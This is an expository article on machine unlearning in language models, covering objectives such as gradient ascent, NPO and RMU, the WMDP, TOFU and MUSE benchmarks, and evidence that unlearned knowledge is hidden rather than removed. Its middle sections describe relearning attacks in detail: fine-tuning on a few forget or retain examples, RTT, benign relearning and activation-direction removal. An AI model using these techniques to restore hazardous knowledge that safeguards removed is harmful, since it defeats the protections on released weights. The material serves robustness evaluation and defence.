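# Optimisation Methods for Machine Unlearning That Resists Relearning

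## Machine unlearning as an optimisation problem

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training spreads what such a model learns over billions of numbers, called weights, so nobody can look up a fact among them and delete it. The dependable way to remove the influence of some documents is to train a new model without them. Doing this for every request would be far too expensive, so researchers instead fine-tune the existing model, training it briefly with an objective designed to remove the unwanted knowledge.

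Privacy motivated early work on machine unlearning. A model can repeat personal data from its training text, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) cites European and Californian privacy laws that oblige companies to delete a person's data on request. Copyright is another motive, since models can reproduce passages of books such as the Harry Potter novels. The most important motive for safety is to remove hazardous knowledge, because an assistant that is good at biology might help someone overcome the practical obstacles to making a weapon.

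Some of these uses require more thorough unlearning than others. In their survey of the field, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue that a copyright holder may be satisfied if the model stops producing the text in ordinary use. For hazardous knowledge, they require true forgetting, which means the model must be equivalent to one that never saw the material. They conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves this.

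Durability matters most when a developer releases the weights. A company that serves a model over its own interface can restrict who fine-tunes it, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them freely, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) put open-weight models six to twelve months behind the closed frontier, a figure they take from publications of 2024 and 2025. If the lag is still about that size, a dangerous capability in a closed model would reach freely downloadable weights within roughly a year. Xiao and colleagues also note that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can bring forgotten knowledge back, so people can undo the unlearning without intending to.

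### The standard objective

Unlearning starts from two collections of text. The forget set, $\mathcal{D}_f$, holds the data whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set, $\mathcal{D}_r$, holds data on which the model's behaviour should not change. In the idealised version of the problem, the two sets together make up the whole training set, and the goal is the model that training on $\mathcal{D}_r$ alone would have produced.

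Hazardous knowledge is harder to separate, because nobody has a list of every sentence from which a model learned virology. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, therefore approximated the forget set with research papers from PubMed for biology and selected passages from GitHub for cybersecurity. For the retain set they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also assembled retain sets closer to the hazardous subjects, but found that these tended to restore the knowledge they were trying to remove.

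Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the standard problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_r).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and the developer looks for the weights that make the sum as small as possible. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model forgets. The retain loss $\ell_r$, often the ordinary training loss, stays low while the model does well on the retain set. The factor $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. It has no natural scale. Fan and colleagues searched values between 1 and 2.5 for methods that act on output probabilities, and between 800 and 1,600 for a method that acts on internal activations.

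The search uses gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the total loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. A run can be short. Fan and colleagues used 125 to 150 steps on a model with seven billion parameters. The objective covers only the model as it is when the run ends, with no term for anything someone might do to the weights afterwards.

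### Measuring forgetting and utility

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything has, in a sense, forgotten the forget set perfectly. Every test of unlearning therefore also measures utility, the general ability the model retains. The usual measure is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, or the loss on ordinary text.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. It has 4,157 questions in one version of Li and colleagues' paper, *The WMDP Benchmark*, and 3,668 in the conference version. By design, the questions leave out the most dangerous information and cover its precursors and closely related topics, on the reasoning that a model without the precursors is unlikely to have the rest. The real questions need specialist knowledge, but this harmless, invented example shows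 the format: "Which part of a cell releases most of its usable energy? (A) nucleus, (B) mitochondrion, (C) ribosome, (D) cell wall."

Fan and colleagues define unlearning effectiveness (UE) as one minus accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions, so higher values mean more forgetting. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing gives a UE of 0.75, which is the sensible target. A model that scored well above 0.75 would have to know the right answers to avoid them so reliably. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B, the open model in many of these experiments, answered 65.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly in Li and colleagues' tests, a UE of about 0.35. Reaching the target would therefore raise its UE by only about 0.4.

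*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), tests unlearning on invented facts, so researchers know where the model learned them. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each, covering matters such as birthplace, genre, prizes and the parents' professions. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. They compare the result with the ideal outcome, a model fine-tuned without those authors. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the probabilities the two models assign to true answers relative to false ones, and researchers treat a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A separate utility score measures performance on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

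MUSE deals with copyrighted text, using the Harry Potter books in one part and BBC news articles in another. *MUSE* (2024) describes creating its knowledge questions by giving GPT-4 an excerpt and requesting a question that only the excerpt can answer, with a short answer copied from it exactly. Given a report on a council meeting, for example, GPT-4 might write a question about which street the council had closed to traffic, with the street's name as the answer. A separate MUSE score measures the model's verbatim reproduction of the text.

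### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

The simplest forget loss runs training backwards. Ordinary training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Gradient ascent lowers it, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}$ is the average over the forget set. In one update, the computer takes a batch of forget examples, finds the change of weights that would make their answers more likely, and applies the reverse. (The name refers to climbing the ordinary prediction loss.)

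The loss is the logarithm of the answer's probability, so it has no lower bound. Suppose the model starts by giving an answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −0.69. Pushing the probability down to 0.01 brings the loss to −4.61. The model then almost never gives the answer, but the optimiser can keep lowering the loss, to −13.82 at a probability of one in a million and −27.63 at one in a trillion. Its steps do not shrink either. Zhang and colleagues show for a simple classifier that the gradient on an already forgotten example keeps a constant size, so the weights keep moving away at a steady speed.

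They call the result catastrophic collapse. When they ran gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, forget quality improved briefly and then fell, utility quickly dropped to zero, and the model wrote gibberish. On the task of forgetting 1% of the data, the best stopping point was the sixth gradient step. Training could be stopped early, but they found no discernible pattern in when to stop.

Gradient difference (often "GradDiff") adds the retain loss:

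$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Each update now makes the forget text less likely and the retain text more likely. This helps but does not fix the fault, because the retain term can never fall below zero while the forget term can fall without limit. A large enough fall in the forget term can therefore offset any amount of damage. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the combination still collapsed. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) likewise reports a significant loss of utility on TOFU and attributes it to the gradient-ascent term. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that the existing methods it compared left models giving mostly nonsensical answers about the forgotten authors. In the WMDP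 experiments, LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with other losses, lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity accuracy only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.5% to 45.2% and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

Gradient ascent still has advantages. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that it affects the targeted data more than its gentler successor NPO does, and interprets this as a sign that it is better at removing them. A short, carefully tuned run can also avoid the worst damage to the model. Fan and colleagues used gradient difference to bring Zephyr-7B to a UE of 0.73 with an MMLU accuracy of 43%, almost exactly what they got from NPO.

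### Negative preference optimisation

NPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, keeps the direction of gradient ascent and adds a brake. They derived it from direct preference optimisation, a way of training a model on pairs of answers so that the preferred one becomes more likely than the other. NPO drops the preferred answer and treats the forget text as the dispreferred one. With $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the probabilities of the original model, the loss is

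$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The "1 +" inside the logarithm does the work. As the model's probability for the forget text goes to zero, the loss goes to zero too and can fall no further. An NPO update is a gradient-ascent update in which each example carries a weight,

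$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}},$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets that example. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting probability of 0.5, the formulas give these values:

| Probability of the forget text | Gradient-ascent loss | NPO loss | NPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
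| 0.000001 | −13.82 | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |

Gradient ascent keeps a weight of 1 in every row. In practice researchers choose a much smaller $\beta$ (Fan and colleagues used 0.1 on MUSE), which makes NPO's weight fall more slowly as the passage becomes less likely. As $\beta \to 0$, NPO becomes gradient ascent. But the weight can still become small at a small $\beta$, because $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a whole passage, which falls fast. If each token of a 50-token answer becomes half as likely, the answer's probability falls to $2^{-50}$ of its original value, and even at $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is down to about 0.06.

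Zhang and colleagues also prove that NPO moves the weights away from their starting point much more slowly than gradient ascent does. Their proof covers logistic regression on forget examples that barely overlap, a setting much simpler than a language model. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Once an NPO run is well under way, taking ten times as many steps adds only a roughly fixed distance. NPO still drifts, but slowly enough that the exact stopping point matters far less.

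Experiments on TOFU support this. In the task of forgetting 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that kept forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility. Forget quality even improved as the weight of the retain loss rose from 0 to 2, then fell as the weight rose further to 5. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer, so the forget loss can act on the facts.

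NPO does more damage to retained abilities on other benchmarks. In Fan and colleagues' tests on the Books part of MUSE, it reduced verbatim and knowledge memory of the forget set to zero, but it also lowered the knowledge score on the retain set from 67.0 to 34.7. After NPO unlearning on WMDP, Zephyr-7B scored 44% on MMLU, about 14 points below the score Li and colleagues measured for the original model.

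### RMU

RMU, representation misdirection for unlearning, ignores output probabilities and acts on the hidden activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the full loss, here with $\lambda$ for the retain factor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\mathrm{ref}}(t) \rVert_2^2\Big].$$

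$M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer for the token $t$, $M_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)$ is the same activation in the original model, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1 and a random direction, and the coefficient $c$ scales it. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that the entries of $\mathbf{u}$ come from random draws between 0 and 1. Both terms are squared distances, so neither can decrease to minus infinity as the objective does in gradient ascent.

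Each update runs forget text through the model up to the chosen layer and measures how far each token's activation is from $c\,\mathbf{u}$. For retain text, it measures the distance from the original activations. It then adjusts a few layers to reduce both distances. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the target layer and the set of trainable layers as separate choices; Fan and colleagues changed only layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B's 32. After these updates, the later layers receive much the same noise whatever the hazardous text is about.

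One version of Li and colleagues' paper describes a similar method, CUT, which replaces the random direction with the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at…" and "You are an expert at…" some hazardous topic. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The MMLU average somewhat understates the damage, because accuracy dropped heavily on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forgotten ones.

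RMU has different weaknesses from gradient ascent. It depends on the coefficient $c$. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) finds that RMU works when $c$ exceeds the typical length of the forget activations, and the paper's variant, Adaptive RMU, sets $c$ as a multiple of that length to avoid a search over every layer. RMU is also highly sensitive to keywords, according to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. After one hazardous term, it distorts the activations of every later token in the prompt. RMU's small loss of utility doesn't carry over to every model either. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU fell from 65.1% to 52.8% for the cybersecurity questions and to 45.5% for biosecurity.

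### What a little fine-tuning does

A relearning attack fine-tunes an unlearned model to recover the forgotten knowledge. Fan and colleagues unlearned Zephyr-7B on the biosecurity part of WMDP with each of the three main methods, then attacked each resulting model. They fine-tuned for one epoch (a single pass) on 20, 40 or 60 examples chosen at random from the forget set, and averaged the results over five such draws.

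| Method | MMLU accuracy | UE before attack | UE after 20 examples | UE after 40 | UE after 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| RMU | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The attack reversed RMU fastest. Fan and colleagues suggest this may be because RMU had changed only three layers, while the attack could change them all. Xiao and colleagues found a similar result on Llama-3.1-8B using retraining on T (RTT), in which the attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the forgotten material and then tests it on the rest. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6% in the original model to 28.7% after RMU, then rose to 54.6% after RTT.

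NPO resisted the attack best, but its UE still fell from 0.74, roughly chance level, to 0.39 after one epoch of training on 40 examples. The original model's UE was about 0.35, so the attack reversed nearly 90% of the forgetting. Forty passages are unlikely to contain the answers to more than a small share of the benchmark's biosecurity questions, so most of the recovered knowledge was probably still in the weights after unlearning.

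## How to tell hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

Fan and colleagues' attacks suggest that most of the biology knowledge the model seemed to forget stayed in its weights. To test this, researchers need an exact definition of removal and an attack whose data cannot teach the model the test answers.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines a fact as removed if the final weights would not have differed in any predictable way had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and a developer trained a model on texts that all gave that year, then made it unlearn the date. If the unlearning truly removes the date, this model's final weights should differ from the real model's only because of randomness in training.

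In symbols, let $Y$ be the answer to the question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

$$I\big(U(\theta),\, Y\big) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a date is equally likely to be 1948 or 1949 before we examine the weights, identifying it takes one bit of information. The weights of a model that has learned the date contain that bit. After complete removal they contain no information about the date, so even someone who studied them with unlimited computing power could only guess at random. Knowledge is hidden when the weights still contain information about the answer but the model does not give that answer in ordinary use.

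Removal can also be partial, since the weights may retain a fraction of a bit of information about an answer. Shankar and colleagues account for this with a middle level between withholding an answer and truly forgetting it. The definition covers only answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge. For example, a model that had lost the date but retained information about what the organisation does would still rule out the year 1200.

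### Why low accuracy proves little

Nobody can compute mutual information for billions of weights, so researchers measure behaviour instead, but a model can have low accuracy whether its knowledge is hidden or removed. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* compares RMU and NPO with a Zephyr-7B model trained only to refuse questions about hazardous topics. Refusal training is not meant to remove knowledge of biology, yet this model's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions fell to 27.9%, slightly below the 29.9% after RMU and the 29.5% after NPO. The scoring counted whichever of the four options the model rated most likely as its answer, so the low score was not simply due to the model declining to answer.

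In the same experiments, the researchers recovered knowledge without any training. They compared the activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous questions, found the average difference at each layer, and removed that one direction per layer while the unlearned model ran. This raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. A single direction per layer could hardly contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so the answers must still have been in the RMU model's weights. With the same treatment, the NPO model reached only 45.1%. NPO may have removed more knowledge, or one direction per layer may describe NPO's changes less accurately.

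Sometimes a different prompt is enough to reveal hidden knowledge. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that simple prompting strategies raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by as much as 1,750% for models treated with RMU or LLMU.

### Retraining on T

Deeb and Roger's own test is retraining on T, or RTT. It has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone guess one another.
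2. Split them at random into two groups, T and V.
3. Unlearn all of them, T and V together.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.

The unlearning covered both T and V, so it may have given the model a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind. Training on T can undo that tendency, which also brings back the facts in V. Those facts can't be inferred from T, so accuracy on V well above guessing must come from information already in the weights.

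Suppose, for example, that a model knows the opening years of ten invented bridges, such as the Corran Bridge (1911) and the Velmere Bridge (1926), and that a test offers four years for each. Two developers unlearn all ten. Each ends up with a model that gets two right, about what guessing would give. One model has lost the years, and the other has only learned to answer bridge questions badly. An RTT attacker trains a copy of each model on eight bridges and tests it on the remaining two, then starts again from a fresh copy with another pair, until every bridge has had its turn in V. The results might look like this:

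| Model | Correct before the attack | Correct in V, over five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unlearned, years hidden | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Unlearned, years removed | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Guessing would produce nine or more correct answers about three times in 100,000. The eight training facts teach the model that bridges of this kind opened in the early twentieth century, so the wrong options must come from the same period. Otherwise, the model could rule them out without any knowledge of the bridge.

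Deeb and Roger's experiments used Llama 3 8B and four collections of facts. The first, *Years*, pairs twentieth-century events with their dates. The second groups the subjects of MMLU into ten broad categories, with some categories in T and another in V. The third is a version of WMDP without near-duplicates, where strict filtering left 785 of 3,260 questions. The fourth, *Random Birthdays*, gives birth years for invented people, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning. V held 157 facts and T held 628. They ran unlearning on plain sentences but attacked and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so a method could not do well just by disrupting one format.

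They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on sentences stating each of a question's wrong answers. For the main results they used only models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained questions. They summarise the outcome as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}.$$

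The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in its original training, whichever method they used. This slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered, because both accuracies include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the way from chance to the original score. Complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 42%, not zero. Even after correcting for guesses, the attack recovered most of the knowledge.

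The results differed for the invented birthdays. RMU again showed high recovery, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35%, so accuracy on V was also below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same attack, so these two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a relatively superficial way that is easier to reverse, and warn that tests on such facts can overestimate robustness. The warning would apply to TOFU, which also uses fine-tuning to add facts about invented authors.

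The birthday result also depended on whether each name in the dataset was unique. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the information. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

A test of whether RTT can find hidden knowledge used a model known to contain it. Only the first half of the layers was trained on the birthdays, reaching 98% accuracy. Those layers were then frozen, and unlearning was applied to the second half. The model also had to keep other birthdays of the same kind, so it had to hide particular people's dates rather than all birthdays. Accuracy on the forgotten dates fell to 35%, and RTT quickly raised it to 83%.

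A low score after RTT does not prove that the knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not recover the facts in V. RTT also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't test the removal of a skill such as programming, where learning one half helps with the other.

### Forget data, retain data and unrelated text

Relearning attacks differ in how much of the tested knowledge a model could learn from their data. Forget data may contain answers to the test, while retain data, such as texts on general biology, should not. Unrelated text might be encyclopaedia articles on other subjects or gibberish. Recovery is stronger evidence that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed when the model could have learned little of it from the data.

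Much of the early work fine-tuned unlearned models on forget data. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B from which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had tried to remove the Harry Potter books in 2023. Its Familiarity, a score based on GPT-4's grading of how well a model continues Harry Potter text, was 77% lower than the original model's. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned it on 800 sentences from the first three books (about 1% of the series) and, in a separate run, on 8,000 (about 10%). After 8,000 sentences, its Familiarity was close to that of the original Llama-2, although the original scored higher still when fine-tuned on the same text.

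The sentences may have taught the model some of what the test measured, which weakens this evidence. Lynch and colleagues have better evidence from a test without fine-tuning. On short-answer trivia about the Harry Potter books, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. It no longer tended to write Harry Potter text but could still answer questions about the books.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, restored forgotten answers by fine-tuning unlearned models on data that did not contain those answers. They call this benign relearning. In one test, they used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten TOFU authors. They then fine-tuned it on questions about some of one author's books and asked about another. The original model gave the title, *Le Petit Sultan*. The unlearned model answered "Tensor Law", but after the fine-tuning it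 gave the correct title again. Such attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning and less often after longer unlearning.

They also tested hazardous knowledge, using general paragraphs based on public articles. They checked that the paragraphs contained no direct answer to any test question, then had a language model grade the attacked model's answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. The unlearning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

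| Unlearning method | Original Zephyr-7B | After unlearning | After benign relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

Hu and colleagues suspect that LoRA makes unlearning easier to reverse, because it changes so little of the model. But their attacks also worked on models in which the unlearning had changed all the weights.

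To see why unrelated-looking text could have this effect, they made Llama-2-7B memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on lists cut off at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, 17 steps of fine-tuning made the model produce it again in every test. With three occurrences the rate was 23%, and with one it was zero. The unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them, so restoring "Anthony" also restored "Mark".

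In the same experiment, fine-tuning on English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back in 100% of tests, compared with 20% for lists of women's names, 9% for gibberish and 0% without fine-tuning. Gibberish can't teach a model which name follows "Anthony", so in those 9% of tests the pair must still have been stored in the weights.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* compared forget data, retain data and Wikipedia text directly, with between 5 and 1,000 examples. These are its accuracies on the biosecurity questions, where the original model scored 64.4%:

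| Model | Before attack | After 5 forget examples | After 10 retain examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Ten retain examples restored almost as much of the RMU model's performance as five forget examples did, and more of the NPO model's. With 1,000 retain examples, all three models recovered fully. The RMU model recovered faster than the model that had only learned to refuse, even though RMU is meant to remove knowledge.

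*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the subject of a harmless text matters less to its success as an attack than an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested. BLUR had concluded that text on the forgotten subject works best, but much of this advantage disappeared once every dataset had the same number of training steps. On a Harry Potter test, even the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" brought back about as much as text about wizards.

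Yoon and colleagues think the form of the sentences matters more. They made a model forget ten TOFU authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names. One attack used other questions about those authors, such as where they were born. Another used questions of the form "What is the full name of the author born in…?", but only about authors the model was meant to remember. The full-name questions restored far more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the other questions recovered nothing, while the full-name questions recovered names within a few steps. Retain data can therefore be a strong attack if it has the right form. This may also help explain the strength of RTT, where T and V share a format.

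The choice of fine-tuning data can reverse the ranking of methods. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds that methods acting on output probabilities, such as NPO, are generally more resistant to relearning from data on the forgotten subject, while methods acting on activations, such as RMU, hold up better against fine-tuning on other subjects.

### Choosing a reference point

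A score after an attack means little without a baseline. The ideal baseline is an otherwise identical model that never saw the forget data, put through the same attack. Whatever this model learns during the attack is ordinary learning, so only recovery beyond that level is evidence that the unlearned model had hidden knowledge.

This reference is easy to obtain for invented facts. Deeb and Roger ran RTT on a model that had never seen the birthdays and got the 31.2% mentioned above. This is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but they took the best result from many runs on 157 questions, so luck alone could explain the difference. For hazardous knowledge, the reference would require pretraining a new model on filtered data, so most researchers use the guessing rate and the original model's score instead.

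### Attack budgets and weak attacks

The attack budget covers the number of examples and training steps, the choice of optimiser and settings, and the attacker's access to forget data. A method that resists a small budget may fail under a larger one, and a poorly tuned attack can make hidden knowledge look removed. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, trained for up to six passes over T and reported the best result. They also tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, and after a wider search over settings they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

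Measuring recovery only at a fixed stopping point is another source of error, because recovery does not rise steadily. In Hu and colleagues' TOFU test, the attack's success fell after 40 steps. Yoon and colleagues therefore give every attack the same maximum number of steps, measure recovery at each step and report the highest value. BLUR measured recovery after one pass over each dataset, so larger datasets got more updates.

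The final test can also be too weak to reveal hidden knowledge. Hu and colleagues easily got an RMU model to answer multiple-choice questions again, but couldn't effectively get it to complete sentences. Testing only sentence completion would have made RMU look robust.

### Models that have collapsed

An attack can also fail because the model no longer works. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tested this by attacking 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the same budget. Each attack fine-tuned the model for five passes over 50 documents from the WMDP forget set, or roughly 60 steps. TRIAGE, their evaluation framework, also measures how much unlearning changed the weights' sensitivity to three kinds of text: the forgotten subject, neighbouring subjects and ordinary Wikipedia articles.

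| State of the model before the attack | Methods | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed, but still working | RMU, Adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

A small recovery is a good sign only if, before the attack, accuracy on the unlearned subject was low and utility was still high. The gradient ascent models recovered far less than RMU, which regained 27.4 points, but they did not meet both conditions. Some had collapsed, and their perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Others were almost unchanged by unlearning, so they had no lost accuracy to regain.

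Ataee and Triantafillou tested only one attack strength, and they claim only to rank the methods at that strength, since a stronger attack would recover more from every model. Using a fixed strength is good for comparing methods, but it can't show that any of them removed the knowledge. A ruined model doesn't necessarily contain less of the knowledge either. In Deeb and Roger's experiments on *Years*, RMU at very high strength lowered accuracy on retained questions to 25%, the level of guessing, but RTT still recovered much of the forgotten material.

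### Unequal starting points

Some papers report the relearning gap, which is accuracy after the attack minus accuracy before it. A small gap seems to mean that little came back, but it can also mean that less had gone in the first place. Xiao and colleagues give both the gap and the final accuracy for several methods on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%. Two of them combine other methods with CIR, which removes widely shared directions from the unlearning gradient. (MCU aims the forget loss at less prominent directions in the activations, and MLP Breaking disrupts the outputs of certain layers.)

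| Method | Before attack | After RTT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 11.6 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |

Accuracy after the attack, read alongside the guessing rate and the original score, is a more useful measure of safety than the gap between accuracy before and after the attack. RMU + CIR + MCU has the smaller gap, but an attacker would end up with a model that answers 43.3% of the questions correctly, about six points more than after MLP Breaking + CIR. MLP Breaking + CIR also began almost five points below the guessing rate, so part of its larger gap is just a return to chance.

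### How much fast relearning proves

When a model relearns quickly, researchers often infer that the knowledge was never removed. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures success partly by how quickly a model relearns the forget data. This is reasonable because a model that still holds most of the information has less to learn.

But if the attack data contain the answers, any competent model will eventually learn them, and one with a good grasp of the surrounding subject may do so quickly. Deeb and Roger object that relearning time is usually measured without a baseline. Suppose an unlearned model regains a set of facts in 50 steps. If a model that never saw those facts takes 500 steps on the same data, something in the unlearned model's weights must have helped, but if it takes 60, the attack provides almost no evidence that the knowledge was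 still there.

Slow relearning doesn't show that knowledge was removed, either. A developer can make a model hard to fine-tune while leaving the knowledge in place, and RepNoise's failure under a wider search shows how such a defence can give a false impression.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* accepts that further training will always allow some relearning, and treats disproportionately fast recovery as evidence that knowledge was hidden. Its retain-data result supports a stronger argument. After RMU, fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples restored 31.7 of the 34.5 percentage points that the model had lost on the biosecurity questions. Ten texts that exclude the hazardous material could not have taught the model hundreds of answers, so the answers were still in the weights. This argument depends on what the data leave out, so it would hold even if recovery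 had taken ten thousand steps. It is a little weaker for attacks that use forget data, such as Fan and colleagues' forty passages, because some of the passages may have contained answers.

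## Robust unlearning as a constrained game between defender and attacker

RTT and similar tests can reveal hidden knowledge only after unlearning is over. For forgetting to last, the training objective has to include the attack.

This turns unlearning into a game. The developer, as defender, moves first and releases the weights. The attacker moves second, with the weights in hand. The defender should therefore judge each candidate model by how much forgetting would survive the attacker's best response:

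$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f\big(\theta, a^*(\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_r(\theta) \le \varepsilon, \qquad a^*(\theta) \in \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \ell_a(\theta, a).$$

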